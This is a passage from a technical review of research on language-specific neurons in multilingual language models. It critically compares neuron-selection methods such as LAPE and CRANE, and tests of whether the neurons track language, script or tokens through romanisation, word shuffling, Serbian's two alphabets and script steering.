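Suppressing only the neurons in the last few layers lowered the summarization scores by little more than a point, whereas in the first experiment the scores collapsed almost completely. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller partly because this time they spared neurons associated with English. If so, the earlier collapse was partly due to suppressing neurons that English also uses, and English summaries might have collapsed as well.

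### What the model writes instead

*Language Arithmetics* tested which language takes over by giving models 70 English questions and suppressing the neurons of major languages one after another. Each time the dominant language was suppressed, the model switched to the next most probable one. The study suggests that models have internal fallback mechanisms for choosing a language.

A special mechanism may not be necessary, because the ordinary conversion of scores into probabilities has the same effect. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 90 per cent chance of starting its answer in English, 5 per cent in Spanish, 3 per cent in French and 2 per cent in some other language. If suppression divides the odds of English against every other language by a thousand, English falls to about 1 per cent, while Spanish rises to about 50 and French to about 30 without any direct change to either. If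 Spanish were then suppressed too, French would become the most likely language.

The study's measurements inside the models fit this simpler account. The experimenters converted the residual stream after each layer into tokens, as if that layer were the last, and used fastText to identify the tokens' language. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, English tokens appeared early and persisted to the end, while tokens of the target language emerged mainly in layers 25 to 30. From about layer 20, the probabilities became more evenly spread across languages. So several languages seem to remain possible until late in the model, where most of the candidate neurons are. In the multilingual Aya Expanse models, by contrast, the spread was wide at the start and narrowed towards the end.

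Fallback is evidence for a switch, but weak evidence that English depends on its neurons, because the experimenters obtained it only with negative values that reverse the neurons' contributions, not by setting the neurons to zero.

### Neurons for reading a language and neurons for writing it

A model can also lose only the ability to understand a language, or only the ability to write it. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for separate neurons behind each ability. They propose that some neurons move the residual stream from a region typical of one language into a region that languages share, and that others move it back out before the model writes. We can call the first group inbound neurons and the second outbound neurons.

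To find them, they first averaged the residual stream over many sentences, which gives the centre $C$ of a region. For the shared region they averaged over English sentences and their translations, and for a single language over sentences in that language. If $h$ is the residual stream entering a layer, $A$ the output of the layer's attention part and $v$ the neuron's contribution, the neuron's score is the average over sentences of

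$$\cos(h + A + v,\; C) - \cos(h + A,\; C)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive score means the neuron moves the residual stream closer to the centre. Tezuka and Inoue took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total. They searched for inbound neurons in layers 1 to 20 and for outbound ones in layers 21 to 32.

In intact Llama 3 8B, a Japanese sentence and its English translation have more similar internal states than two unrelated sentences do. Zeroing the inbound neurons removed much of this difference, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Zeroing the inbound neurons also made the model worse at answering factual questions. The table covers questions that the intact model had answered reasonably well. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the correct answer.

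| Language | Intact model | Change, inbound neurons zeroed | Change, random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

This clearly shows that the neurons are necessary for the language, at least for Italian and Dutch, but not that they affect only that language. About 860 of the 1,000 inbound neurons for Dutch are also among the 1,000 for Italian. Except for Japanese, the inbound neurons' values have almost no correlation with the language of the text. Tezuka and Inoue did not report the effect of suppression on English questions.

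The order of the losses also fits the hypothesis poorly. Italian and Dutch lose the most, even though they are already close to English inside the model and should need the least transfer. Perhaps many of their inbound neurons help with answering questions in general.

The outbound neurons are more specific to their language, and Tezuka and Inoue think some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies are highly likely to be of this kind. Even so, Dutch and Italian share about 675 of their 1,000 outbound neurons, Japanese and Korean about 540, and Japanese and Dutch about 370. Suppressing one language's outbound neurons therefore also suppresses many of its relatives' neurons, so a close relative may be a poor fallback even when it is the next most probable language. The grades from LLaMA-2 70B are consistent with this, since French did no better than Spanish after the Spanish neurons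 were suppressed.

### Selecting neurons by their contribution to predictions

*CRANE* starts from the model's predictions instead of the neurons' activity. It works in four steps:

1. The program runs texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese through LLaMA-2 7B. For each text, it divides the model's output score among the units of the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then divides each share among the units of the layer before, and so on back through the model. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and each neuron ends up with a share, called its relevance.
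2. It adds up each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text. Every neuron then has one value per text, and so a distribution of values for each language.
3. It selects neurons whose distribution is strongly concentrated in a few extreme values for the target language but not for the other languages.
4. It sets the outputs of the selected neurons to zero and tests the model in all three languages.

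The third step uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is an odd measure of importance. A neuron with a relevance of 10 in one text out of a hundred and zero in the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while a neuron with a relevance of 10 in half the texts and zero in the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Replacing 10 with 0.001 changes neither figure. The rule favours neurons that matter in a few Vietnamese texts over neurons that matter in most of them, and it ignores how much they matter. The suppression test is therefore needed to show whether the selected neurons are important.

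The table gives accuracy in per cent on a multiple-choice test in each language. Guessing would score about 25.

| Neurons suppressed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| *CRANE*, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| *CRANE*, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| *CRANE*, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
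| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| Random, matched to English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

The specificity score, LangSpec-F1, combines two ratios. If $\Delta$ is the loss in the target language, $\Delta'$ the largest loss in any other language and $S$ the original accuracy in the target language, then

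$$P = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta'}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppressing *CRANE*'s Vietnamese neurons lowers accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English, so $P$ is 0.58. The Vietnamese loss is 40 per cent of the original accuracy, so $R$ is 0.40 and the score is 0.47.

That is far above LAPE's score, but general damage can also produce a high score. An intervention that reduced all three languages to zero from equal starting points would have a $P$ of 0.5, an $R$ of 1 and a score of 0.67, higher than any in the table. Suppressing the Vietnamese neurons comes close to such general damage in this test. Vietnamese falls to the level of guessing, English loses half of its margin above guessing and Chinese loses two thirds. *CRANE*'s Chinese neurons do worse than random ones, and suppressing them harms Vietnamese more than Chinese.

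The best evidence for selectivity comes from suppressing the same Vietnamese neurons in a different model, LLaMA-2 7B Chat, which had further training for conversation. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. On open-ended questions, graded from 1 to 10, scores fell by 2.1 points in Vietnamese, 1.3 in Chinese and less than 0.1 in English. These neurons do seem to matter more for Vietnamese, although suppressing them also hurts Chinese performance.

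Suppressing LAPE's neurons had almost no effect in either model, which conflicts with the large losses that Tang and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 70B. The type of test can't fully explain the difference, because suppressing these neurons also had little effect on open-ended answers here. Model size and language may both contribute. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing LAPE's neurons multiplies perplexity by 5.6 on Japanese but by only 1.1 on Spanish.

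### Comparing the full range of values

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* still compares each neuron across languages, but without reducing its value to active or inactive. Under LAPE, a neuron with a value near 2 on French and near 0.5 on other languages has high entropy because it is positive on all text, even though its value easily distinguishes French. The same is true of a neuron that is negative on English and positive on other languages.

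For each neuron, the method records the values on 100,000 tokens in each of seven languages. If $p_k(v)$ is the distribution of values on language $k$, the overlap of two languages is

$$S_{k,k'} = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

The overlap ranges from 0, when no value occurs in both languages, to 1, when the distributions are identical. For each neuron, the program divides the seven languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It labels the neuron with the smaller group. The program lists a neuron only if every overlap between the groups is below a threshold, about 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B.

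This gives 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for sets of languages. Chinese has only 27 of its own because it shares most of its neurons with Japanese, so selecting neurons for single languages misses most of the effect on Chinese.

To suppress a neuron, the researchers set it to its average on the other languages. They measured the damage as the increase in the average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Averaged over the seven languages, suppressing their neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as suppressing LAPE's. The total damage was about twice as large, and there was very little damage to the other languages. The next table shows the factor by which perplexity on the target language rose, for both lists and both ways of suppressing them.

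| Neurons and intervention | English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, zero | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Distribution-aware, zero | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| LAPE, other languages' average | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Distribution-aware, other languages' average | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

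Much of the advantage depends on the intervention. With zeroing, the damage per neuron is still about 2.4 times LAPE's, but the total damage is slightly smaller.

The researchers checked whether the damage came simply from shifting activations by a large amount. They chose random neurons from the same layers and shifted each by the same number of its own standard deviations as the neurons on their list. The damage was only about 1 per cent as large, and no greater for the target language than for the others. This control is much better than zeroing random neurons, but it does not match how much each neuron normally adds to the residual stream. A shift of two standard deviations may therefore be a small change for a neuron that is usually barely active.

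Suppression also lowered the models' scores on tasks, but they kept most of their ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing a language's neurons from the new list lowered reading comprehension accuracy in that language by 4.9 points on average, about a fifth of the margin above guessing, and left the other languages unchanged. Suppressing LAPE's neurons lowered it by 2.8 points, also with almost no effect on other languages, so they do have a selective effect in this model. On mathematics problems, scores fell by 9.4 points with the new list and 7.0 with LAPE.

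### English neurons that have to stay quiet

The two lists differ most for English. Suppressing LAPE's 61 English neurons has no measurable effect on perplexity, whichever method is used. The new list has 188 English neurons, and setting them to their average on other languages multiplies perplexity on English by 4.3. Setting them to zero raises it by only about 1 per cent.

About 70 per cent of these neurons have a negative average on English text, while the whole set averages 0.69 on other languages. Replacing their values with that average therefore switches many of them on. English survives without these neurons' contribution, so it does not seem to need what they add, but it does need them to stay inactive. One could equally call many of them neurons for languages other than English.

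The study's switching test supports this description. The neurons with negative averages on English could switch Llama 3.1 8B out of English, and the 68 strongest of them did so about as often as the whole group. The 68 with positive averages succeeded in only 15 per cent of cases. When the aim was to produce English, the neurons with positive averages succeeded in 96 per cent of cases and those with negative averages in 71 per cent.

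A larger set of switching tests, again averaged over six languages, shows how much the direction matters:

| Switch in Llama 3.1 8B | LAPE | Single-language neurons | With multi-language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages to English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 |
| English to other languages | 0.5 | 58.9 | 86.5 |
| Other languages to Chinese | 65.2 | 13.7 | 76.2 |

The figures are percentages of outputs in the intended language. LAPE's near-perfect rate is for switching into English, which these models tend to write anyway. The comparison is not quite fair to LAPE, because the researchers set its source-language neurons to zero but set those found by their own method to the other languages' average. But this difference can't explain why LAPE fails to switch out of English, since neither treatment of its English neurons affects perplexity.

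The same thing may happen on a smaller scale in other languages. The Spanish neurons on the new list have an average value of −0.01 on other languages, so the replacement value for a typical one is close to zero. Yet zeroing these neurons multiplies perplexity on Spanish by 1.2, while using the replacement values multiplies it by 6.3. The most likely explanation is that a few neurons with much higher values on other languages than on Spanish cause most of the damage when the replacement switches them on.

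### A bad idea or a bad selection?

The main evidence that LAPE's weak results come from how it selects neurons is the overlap between its list and the distribution-aware method's. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons, 989 of which the distribution-aware method also selects. Suppressing those 989 damages the target language more than twice as much as suppressing LAPE's other 3,598, and damages other languages far less. LAPE's list therefore contains a small group of neurons with strong, selective effects among many with weak, diffuse ones. On this reading, weak results with LAPE are little evidence about language neurons in general. Splitting LAPE's list the same way in SmolLM3-3B gives a similar result, so the pattern is not limited to one model.

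The case against the idea is that better selection methods have not found neurons that contain a language. Suppressing the neurons on the best list so far leaves a model with about four fifths of its margin above guessing in reading comprehension. *CRANE* removes more ability but also harms other languages, and the neurons that Tezuka and Inoue found necessary for Italian are mostly the same as those for Dutch. Removing the contribution of the supposed English neurons does not harm the model's English. The distribution-aware result is also somewhat circular, because the method picks the neurons whose values differ most between languages and then shifts their values by exactly that difference.

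The first reading explains LAPE's failures better. LAPE ignores negative values, which is a defect, and correcting it makes a large difference. But the correction also changes what the experiments are about. In the original idea, a language neuron supplies something the language needs. Many of the neurons that now do the most damage when suppressed seem to belong to a system that keeps languages apart, and the model can use a language normally as long as the neurons for competing languages stay inactive. Tang and colleagues' results for Chinese and Japanese, where zeroing alone is harmful, still fit the original idea. For Spanish and French, one could divide the neurons by whether they are more or less active on the language than on other languages, and suppress the two groups separately.

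## Language or script: the same language written in two alphabets

A neuron that LAPE selects for Hindi in ordinary text may respond to Hindi itself, to Devanagari letters, or to tokens that are frequent in Hindi text. To separate these possibilities, researchers can keep the language and change the script. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, writing पानी ("water") as "pani". The words and grammar stay the same, but all the letters and nearly all the tokens change.

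### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose LAPE selects Hindi neurons using a set of sentences, then does so again after the appearance of those sentences is changed. The table shows whether LAPE should select the same neurons both times.

| What the neurons respond to | Devanagari to Latin letters | "pānī" to "pani" | Normal to random word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language itself | same | same | same |
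| The script | different | same | same |
| Frequent tokens | different | partly different | same |
| Word order | same | same | different |

Changing the script tests whether the neurons represent the language, but it can't separate the effect of the script from that of the tokens, because the two alphabets share no letters and so the tokens change too. Removing the accents from the Latin version can help separate them, since it changes many tokens but not the script. Shuffling the words can only rule out word order as an explanation, because a scrambled French sentence is still easy to recognize as French.

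Comparing different languages gives only hints about whether language neurons depend on language or script. In SeaLLMs-v3 7B, Rahmanisa and colleagues found that LAPE's neuron lists for Chinese and Japanese overlap. The two languages are unrelated but share many characters, which suggests that script or tokens matter. However, the lists for Vietnamese and Thai also overlap moderately, although Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and Thai has its own script.

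### Different letters, different neurons

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues ran the script test on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They used 997 sentences, each in eleven languages. English and Spanish already use the Latin alphabet. For the other nine (Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean), a standard program converted every sentence into Latin letters, once with accents and once without. They then ran LAPE from scratch on each of the three versions and compared the resulting lists of language neurons.

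Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 neurons have 46 in common, their similarity is 46/154, or 0.30. The similarity between the lists for native-script and romanised text was usually lower than 0.30. It was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Lists of equal length would share about a fifth of their neurons at 0.11 and two fifths at 0.25. The romanised lists had almost no neurons in common with the English one.

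This is strong evidence against the idea that most of these neurons represent a language regardless of script. Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, but that description fits the 1B model better than the 8B one. Two random lists, each containing one per cent of a model's neurons, would have a similarity of about 0.005. Even the smaller overlap is therefore far above chance, and some neurons seem to be tied to a language in both scripts.

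The lack of overlap with English is less informative, because LAPE almost guarantees it. When all eleven languages are written in Latin letters, a neuron that responds to those letters fires on all of them and has high entropy, so LAPE does not select it for any language. Romanised Hindi and English could therefore share many active neurons but none that LAPE selects.

Removing the accents also changed the lists. The two romanised versions overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the native version, although both use the Latin alphabet. A neuron for Latin letters fires equally on both romanised versions and is on neither list, so it can't explain why their lists differ. This suggests that the difference comes from tokens rather than script, which is plausible given how these models divide text. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer tokenizers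 such as Llama 3's split Devanagari characters into bytes. A neuron that responds to these fragments would fire on a large share of the tokens in any Hindi text written in Devanagari, but never on the romanised word "pani".

Different input tokens may not fully explain the difference. Verma and colleagues argue that if they did, the difference should disappear in deeper layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the lists rises towards the middle of the model but peaks at only about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16. However, the later layers prepare the output tokens, which also differ between scripts, so the lists may diverge again there.

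They repeated the test with sparse autoencoder features, using a variant of LAPE from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025). In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was low in every layer. Andrylie and colleagues had a language model describe such features, and the descriptions also suggest that tokens matter. Two English features in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B respond to items such as conjunctions, prepositions, pronouns and punctuation, which occur in almost every English sentence.

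### Does the model understand the romanised text?

The neurons might differ only because the model doesn't recognize romanized Hindi as Hindi. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues gave the models eight examples and then had them translate both versions into English. The table shows some of their scores, where 1 means the translation matches the reference perfectly in meaning.

| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, native | Romanised | Llama 3 8B, native | Romanised | Gemma 2 9B, native | Romanised |
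|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They conclude that the models understand romanised text but still process it separately. This is convincing for Russian in the two larger models, but not for Japanese. The 1B model, on which they ran most of their analyses, understands very little romanised text in any of these languages except Russian. Overlap and understanding are both higher in the 8B model than in the 1B model, so poor understanding may explain part of the separation. It can hardly explain all of it, since the overlap stayed low even for languages the larger models translated well.

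### Shuffling the words

In a second test, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence and selected the neurons again. This time the similarity between the lists was about 0.60, so lists of equal length would share three quarters of their neurons. The similarity often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages.

Shuffling destroys most of the grammar but doesn't change the letters, the words or their frequencies. Neurons that stay on the list can't depend much on word order, so they must respond to something in individual words or tokens. Together with the romanisation result, this suggests that they respond to surface form. The shuffling result alone would fit equally well with neurons that respond to the language itself, as the table of predictions shows.

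The highest figures may also overstate the result. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a program that shuffled only the pieces between spaces would leave most of their sentences intact. This can't explain the Russian and Bulgarian results, because those languages do put spaces between words.

Shuffling a text keeps its script and vocabulary but still changes the neuron lists, giving a similarity of 0.60. Romanised text scores lower, and the gap should be measured from about 0.60 rather than from 1, although the shuffling test used more text and a somewhat different set of languages.

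### Changing the neurons of each kind

Verma and colleagues then tested whether changing the neurons affects the model's predictions. They took the neurons LAPE had selected only for native script in the romanisation test, and those it had selected for both versions. They replaced the values of the Hindi neurons with their averages on English, and the other way round. They also took the neurons selected only for normal word order in the shuffling test, and those selected for both orders, and set them to zero. The table shows perplexity after the change, divided by perplexity before it, on 100 examples per language.

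| Neurons changed | Llama 3.2 1B, English | Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | Llama 3 8B, English | Llama 3 8B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script only | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 7.74 |
| Native and romanised | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Normal order only | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Normal and random order | 1.12 | 2.79 | 0.93 | 4.35 |

Changing equal numbers of random neurons kept the ratio within about 6 per cent of 1. The neurons that LAPE identifies for Hindi only when it is written in Devanagari clearly matter, while those it identifies in both scripts hardly do. But the same change cuts perplexity to a third in the small model and multiplies it by almost eight in the larger one.

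Verma and colleagues explain this from the models' outputs. The 1B model often switched from Hindi to fluent English, which it predicts easily. Some texts switched to other languages, such as Bengali, and Verma and colleagues attribute the 8B model's higher perplexity to these switches. The explanation makes sense only if they measured perplexity on text the models had written, because a shift towards English should raise perplexity on a fixed Hindi text.

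The absolute perplexities are also odd. For English in the 1B model, a ratio of 1.12 corresponds to an increase of 272 points, so the intact model's perplexity must have been around 2,350. Models of this kind usually score well below 100 on ordinary English prose. The ratios still show that the neurons have an effect, but it's hard to say what a particular ratio means, so the switch to English is better evidence.

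Even this switch to English doesn't show whether the neurons represent Hindi or Devanagari. If they only controlled the script, suppressing them could still make the model write English rather than romanised Hindi, because English is far more common in the training data.

### What the English set contains

Romanisation doesn't change English text, so the English neurons labelled "only for native script" respond to it the same way in both conditions. LAPE must have dropped them from the romanised set because the text in the other languages changed.

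A neuron for Latin letters fires only on English and Spanish in the native version but on all eleven languages in the romanised version, so its entropy can rise from 0.69 to 2.40. It is then no longer listed as an English neuron, although its response to English has not changed.

The English set therefore probably contains many neurons for Latin letters or common Latin-script tokens. Verma and colleagues don't discuss this, but it fits their general claim that script matters. The English and Hindi sets are also not comparable, because a Hindi neuron can leave the list when it stops firing, while an English neuron can leave only because of what happens to other languages. Spanish has a milder version of this problem, since the program may have removed its accents.

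### Which neurons matter most?

Verma and colleagues conclude that a model relies most on neurons that don't respond to surface changes. The shuffling test seems to support this. In Llama 3.2 1B, for all four languages they tested, suppressing the neurons selected for both word orders does more damage than suppressing those selected only for normal order. In the 8B model, this is clear for Hindi and Chinese, but the ratio of the first kind of damage to the second falls below 1 for English, and for French it doesn't differ from the ratio for random neurons.

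The romanisation test gives the opposite result in both Llama models, where the neurons that persist after romanisation have little effect. According to the same study's appendix, representations not tied to script are not causally important, which contradicts the main text.

What each test leaves unchanged explains the apparent contradiction. Shuffling preserves the letters and tokens, so a neuron that passes the shuffling test may well depend on them, and it is misleading to call it insensitive to surface form. In both tests, the neurons with the largest effects could be responding to letters or tokens. The evidence supports this interpretation better than the conclusion in the main text.

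The sets also differ in size, which complicates the comparison. At a similarity of 0.11, about four times as many neurons are specific to native script as appear on both lists. At 0.60, the neurons on both lists outnumber those specific to normal word order by about three to one. If Hindi is typical, the set with the larger effect was also the larger set in both tests in the 1B model. The random controls match the size of each set but don't correct for the difference in size between sets.

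The results for Gemma 2 2B are inconclusive. Replacing its Hindi neurons for both scripts gives a ratio of 2.23 rather than about 1.05, which suggests that these neurons matter in this model. But in the shuffling experiment on Gemma, changing only random neurons gave ratios from 0.15 to 3.15, so differences between the sets mean little.

The most telling evidence is that the models mixed scripts within words after Verma and colleagues set the neurons for both word orders to zero. In one Hindi continuation by Llama 3.2 1B, the word "criminal" begins with a Devanagari letter and ends in Latin ones. In another, the Hindi word for "tenants" appears as किरायedarों, with four Latin letters in the middle. Gemma produced similar mixtures, some with Cyrillic or Arabic letters. The researchers did not see this mixing after changing random neurons or those for normal order only. Suppressing the neurons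 for both orders thus interferes with the model's ability to stay in one script, even when the word is still Hindi, as in the second example.

### Why the lists may exaggerate the difference

The program that romanised the text doesn't spell words as people do. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) give an example from a similar rule-based program, which produced "jisakaa matalab" where Hindi speakers say "jiska matlab" ("whose meaning"), because it writes vowels that nobody pronounces. A model may have seen a lot of text with the natural spelling and hardly any with the program's. Verma and colleagues mention a dataset with more natural romanisation, but they report no results from it.

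Selecting the neurons again for each version can also exaggerate small differences, because LAPE uses an activity threshold. A neuron just above the threshold on native Hindi and just below it on romanised Hindi appears on only one of the two lists. The test for sparse features is especially strict, since a feature must be active in 98 per cent of the examples in at least one language. It would be more informative to keep the native Hindi list fixed and report how often each of its neurons fires on romanised Hindi.

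LAPE makes this worse because its results depend on which languages are compared. Romanising nine languages at once changes the comparison for each of them, as the English neurons show. One could instead romanise only Hindi and leave the other ten languages as they are, so that any change in the Hindi list would come from Hindi itself.

Finally, an overlap between lists of neurons does not show how activating those neurons would change a model's output. If activating the Devanagari neurons could also make a model write Hindi in Latin letters, they would represent more than a script, regardless of which lists they appear on.

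### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian avoids the problem of unnatural text because its speakers regularly use both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet, and text converts between the two almost letter by letter. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used Serbian to study five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Karne used 30 groups of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in both alphabets and in English.

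For each sentence, Karne recorded which of about 65,000 sparse features were active at the last token. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between the sets of active features.

| Sentences compared | Smallest model | Largest model | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
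| Original and paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, same script | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Karne concludes that the features represent meaning more than spelling. In the larger models, changing the script of a sentence changes fewer features than rephrasing the sentence. The opposite is true in the smallest model, so this tendency to represent meaning seems to develop with model size.

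This seems to contradict the romanisation results because the two studies count different things. Karne counts every active feature, many of which presumably represent the sentence's topic. A sentence about rain should activate features for rain in either alphabet. Verma and colleagues count only the units that LAPE selected for distinguishing languages. A model could use the same features for rain in both alphabets and still have different language neurons for each.

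The unrelated sentences are more informative about language identity. In the largest model, two unrelated Serbian sentences have a similarity of 0.21 whether or not their scripts match, while a Serbian and an English sentence reach only 0.16. So Serbian sentences share something that English lacks and that does not depend on the alphabet. It could be a representation of Serbian, or it could be grammar or typical vocabulary.

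The test is small, though, and covers only the last token of each sentence. If the sentences ended in full stops, that token was the same in both scripts, and the features active there may contain less information about script than those active in the middle of a word. The study didn't change any features, so it can't show that the model uses the shared ones.

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested causally whether a model represents a word's meaning in the same way in both scripts. They had Gemma 2 9B translate a word such as "elephant" from an Indian language into Italian, and copied its internal state at the end of that word into a second prompt that asked for the translation of a different word. Up to a certain layer, the model then gave the Italian for "elephant", with almost the same probability whether the first prompt was in native script or in Latin letters. The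 model thus represents a word's meaning in much the same way for both scripts, but this test does not show how it represents the language.

### Steering a model into romanised Hindi

If script and language are separate inside a model, it should be possible to change one without the other. Gurgurov and colleagues did this in four Llama and Aya models, using Hindi and Arabic with their common romanisations. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over 900 sentences in native script and over the same sentences in Latin letters. While the model answered questions, they added a vector at every layer in the direction of the difference between the two averages.

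In Llama 3.1 8B, a moderate steering strength was enough to switch the script of most answers in either direction. When asked in Devanagari about time management, the model gave relevant advice that began "Aapke samay prabandhan kaushal ko sudharne ke liye" ("to improve your time management skills"). This is Hindi in Latin letters, so steering can make a model write a romanised language. The success rates measure only the script, so an English answer would also have counted as Latin. The evidence that the language stays the same comes from the printed examples.

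The same vectors also worked on languages that weren't used to construct them. An average of the Hindi and Arabic vectors converted answers in Russian, Greek, Thai and other languages into Latin letters. In the opposite direction, the target script varied. Polish sometimes shifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The vector therefore seems to distinguish Latin from non-Latin script in general.

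Gurgurov and colleagues also searched for the parts of the model that control the choice of script. They ran the model on the same prompt in both scripts and copied the output of individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, from one run to the other. Copying the output of five heads at every token switched all Hindi answers from Latin letters to Devanagari, and 77 per cent from Devanagari to Latin letters. Copying it only at the first token switched 36 and 4 per cent, respectively. Copying the output of five random heads had no effect. The choice of script here needs the intervention throughout the answer, whereas a choice of language may persist because the model continues its own text.

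The model also tends to default to Latin letters. When Gurgurov and colleagues set the ten most important heads to zero, 20 per cent of the Devanagari answers changed to Latin letters, while no Latin answer changed to Devanagari. This fits Saji and colleagues' finding that, in six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese, pieces of romanised words appeared in the last layers before the native script did.

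The separation between script and language is not perfect. In one example, the model started a story in Marathi, and copying the heads was supposed to change only its script. The new version used Latin letters but was in Hindi. Romanised Hindi is probably much more common in the training data than romanised Marathi, so changing the script can also change the most probable language.

Shim and colleagues separated script from language in Whisper, a speech-to-text model. A vector derived from the two Serbian alphabets made it write spoken Hindi and Russian in Latin letters, with character-level similarity to the reference text of 69 per cent for Hindi and 67 per cent for Russian. A similar vector made it write Italian in Cyrillic, but with only 43 per cent similarity. Hardly anyone writes Italian in Cyrillic, so the model can't simply have been copying a familiar combination of language and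 script.

None of these interventions used language neurons, and nobody seems to have tried one that does. Gurgurov and colleagues don't rule out that language neurons compute the signal the attention heads pass on. The neurons that LAPE finds for Hindi in both scripts would be the best place to look for a representation of the language. If activating them made a model write Hindi, and a script vector then determined whether it used Devanagari or Latin letters, the case that these neurons represent the language rather than the script would be much stronger. Changing them has had little effect in the Llama models so far, but those tests only replaced their values with those from another language.

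## Language or vocabulary: switching between languages that share a script

The tests with two alphabets suggest that many candidate language neurons depend on the script a text is written in. But script can't be the whole explanation, because activating such neurons also switches models between languages that share a script. It is harder to tell from these switches whether the neurons represent a language or only make its typical words more likely.

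### From steering to representation

The argument that the neurons represent a language has three steps:

1. Some neurons fire mainly on French text.
2. Setting them to their usual French values makes the model write French.
3. Therefore, these neurons represent French.

The first two steps hold in several models. In XGLM-564M, Kojima and colleagues raised the share of French texts from 0 to 90 per cent, with similar results for German and Spanish. If the neurons only promoted Latin letters, they could not produce French in one run and German in another.

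The method also works for Indonesian, which uses the same 26 letters as English, so special letters such as ç or ß can't explain this either. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports switching Llama 3.1 8B out of English using the English neurons that have negative averages on English text. This worked in 57 per cent of cases for Indonesian, 90 for French, 74 for both Spanish and Chinese, and 71 for Japanese. Changing script therefore did not make the switch noticeably easier or harder.

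The third step does not follow from the first two, because neurons without any representation of French could pass the same tests.

### Neurons that only favour common French tokens

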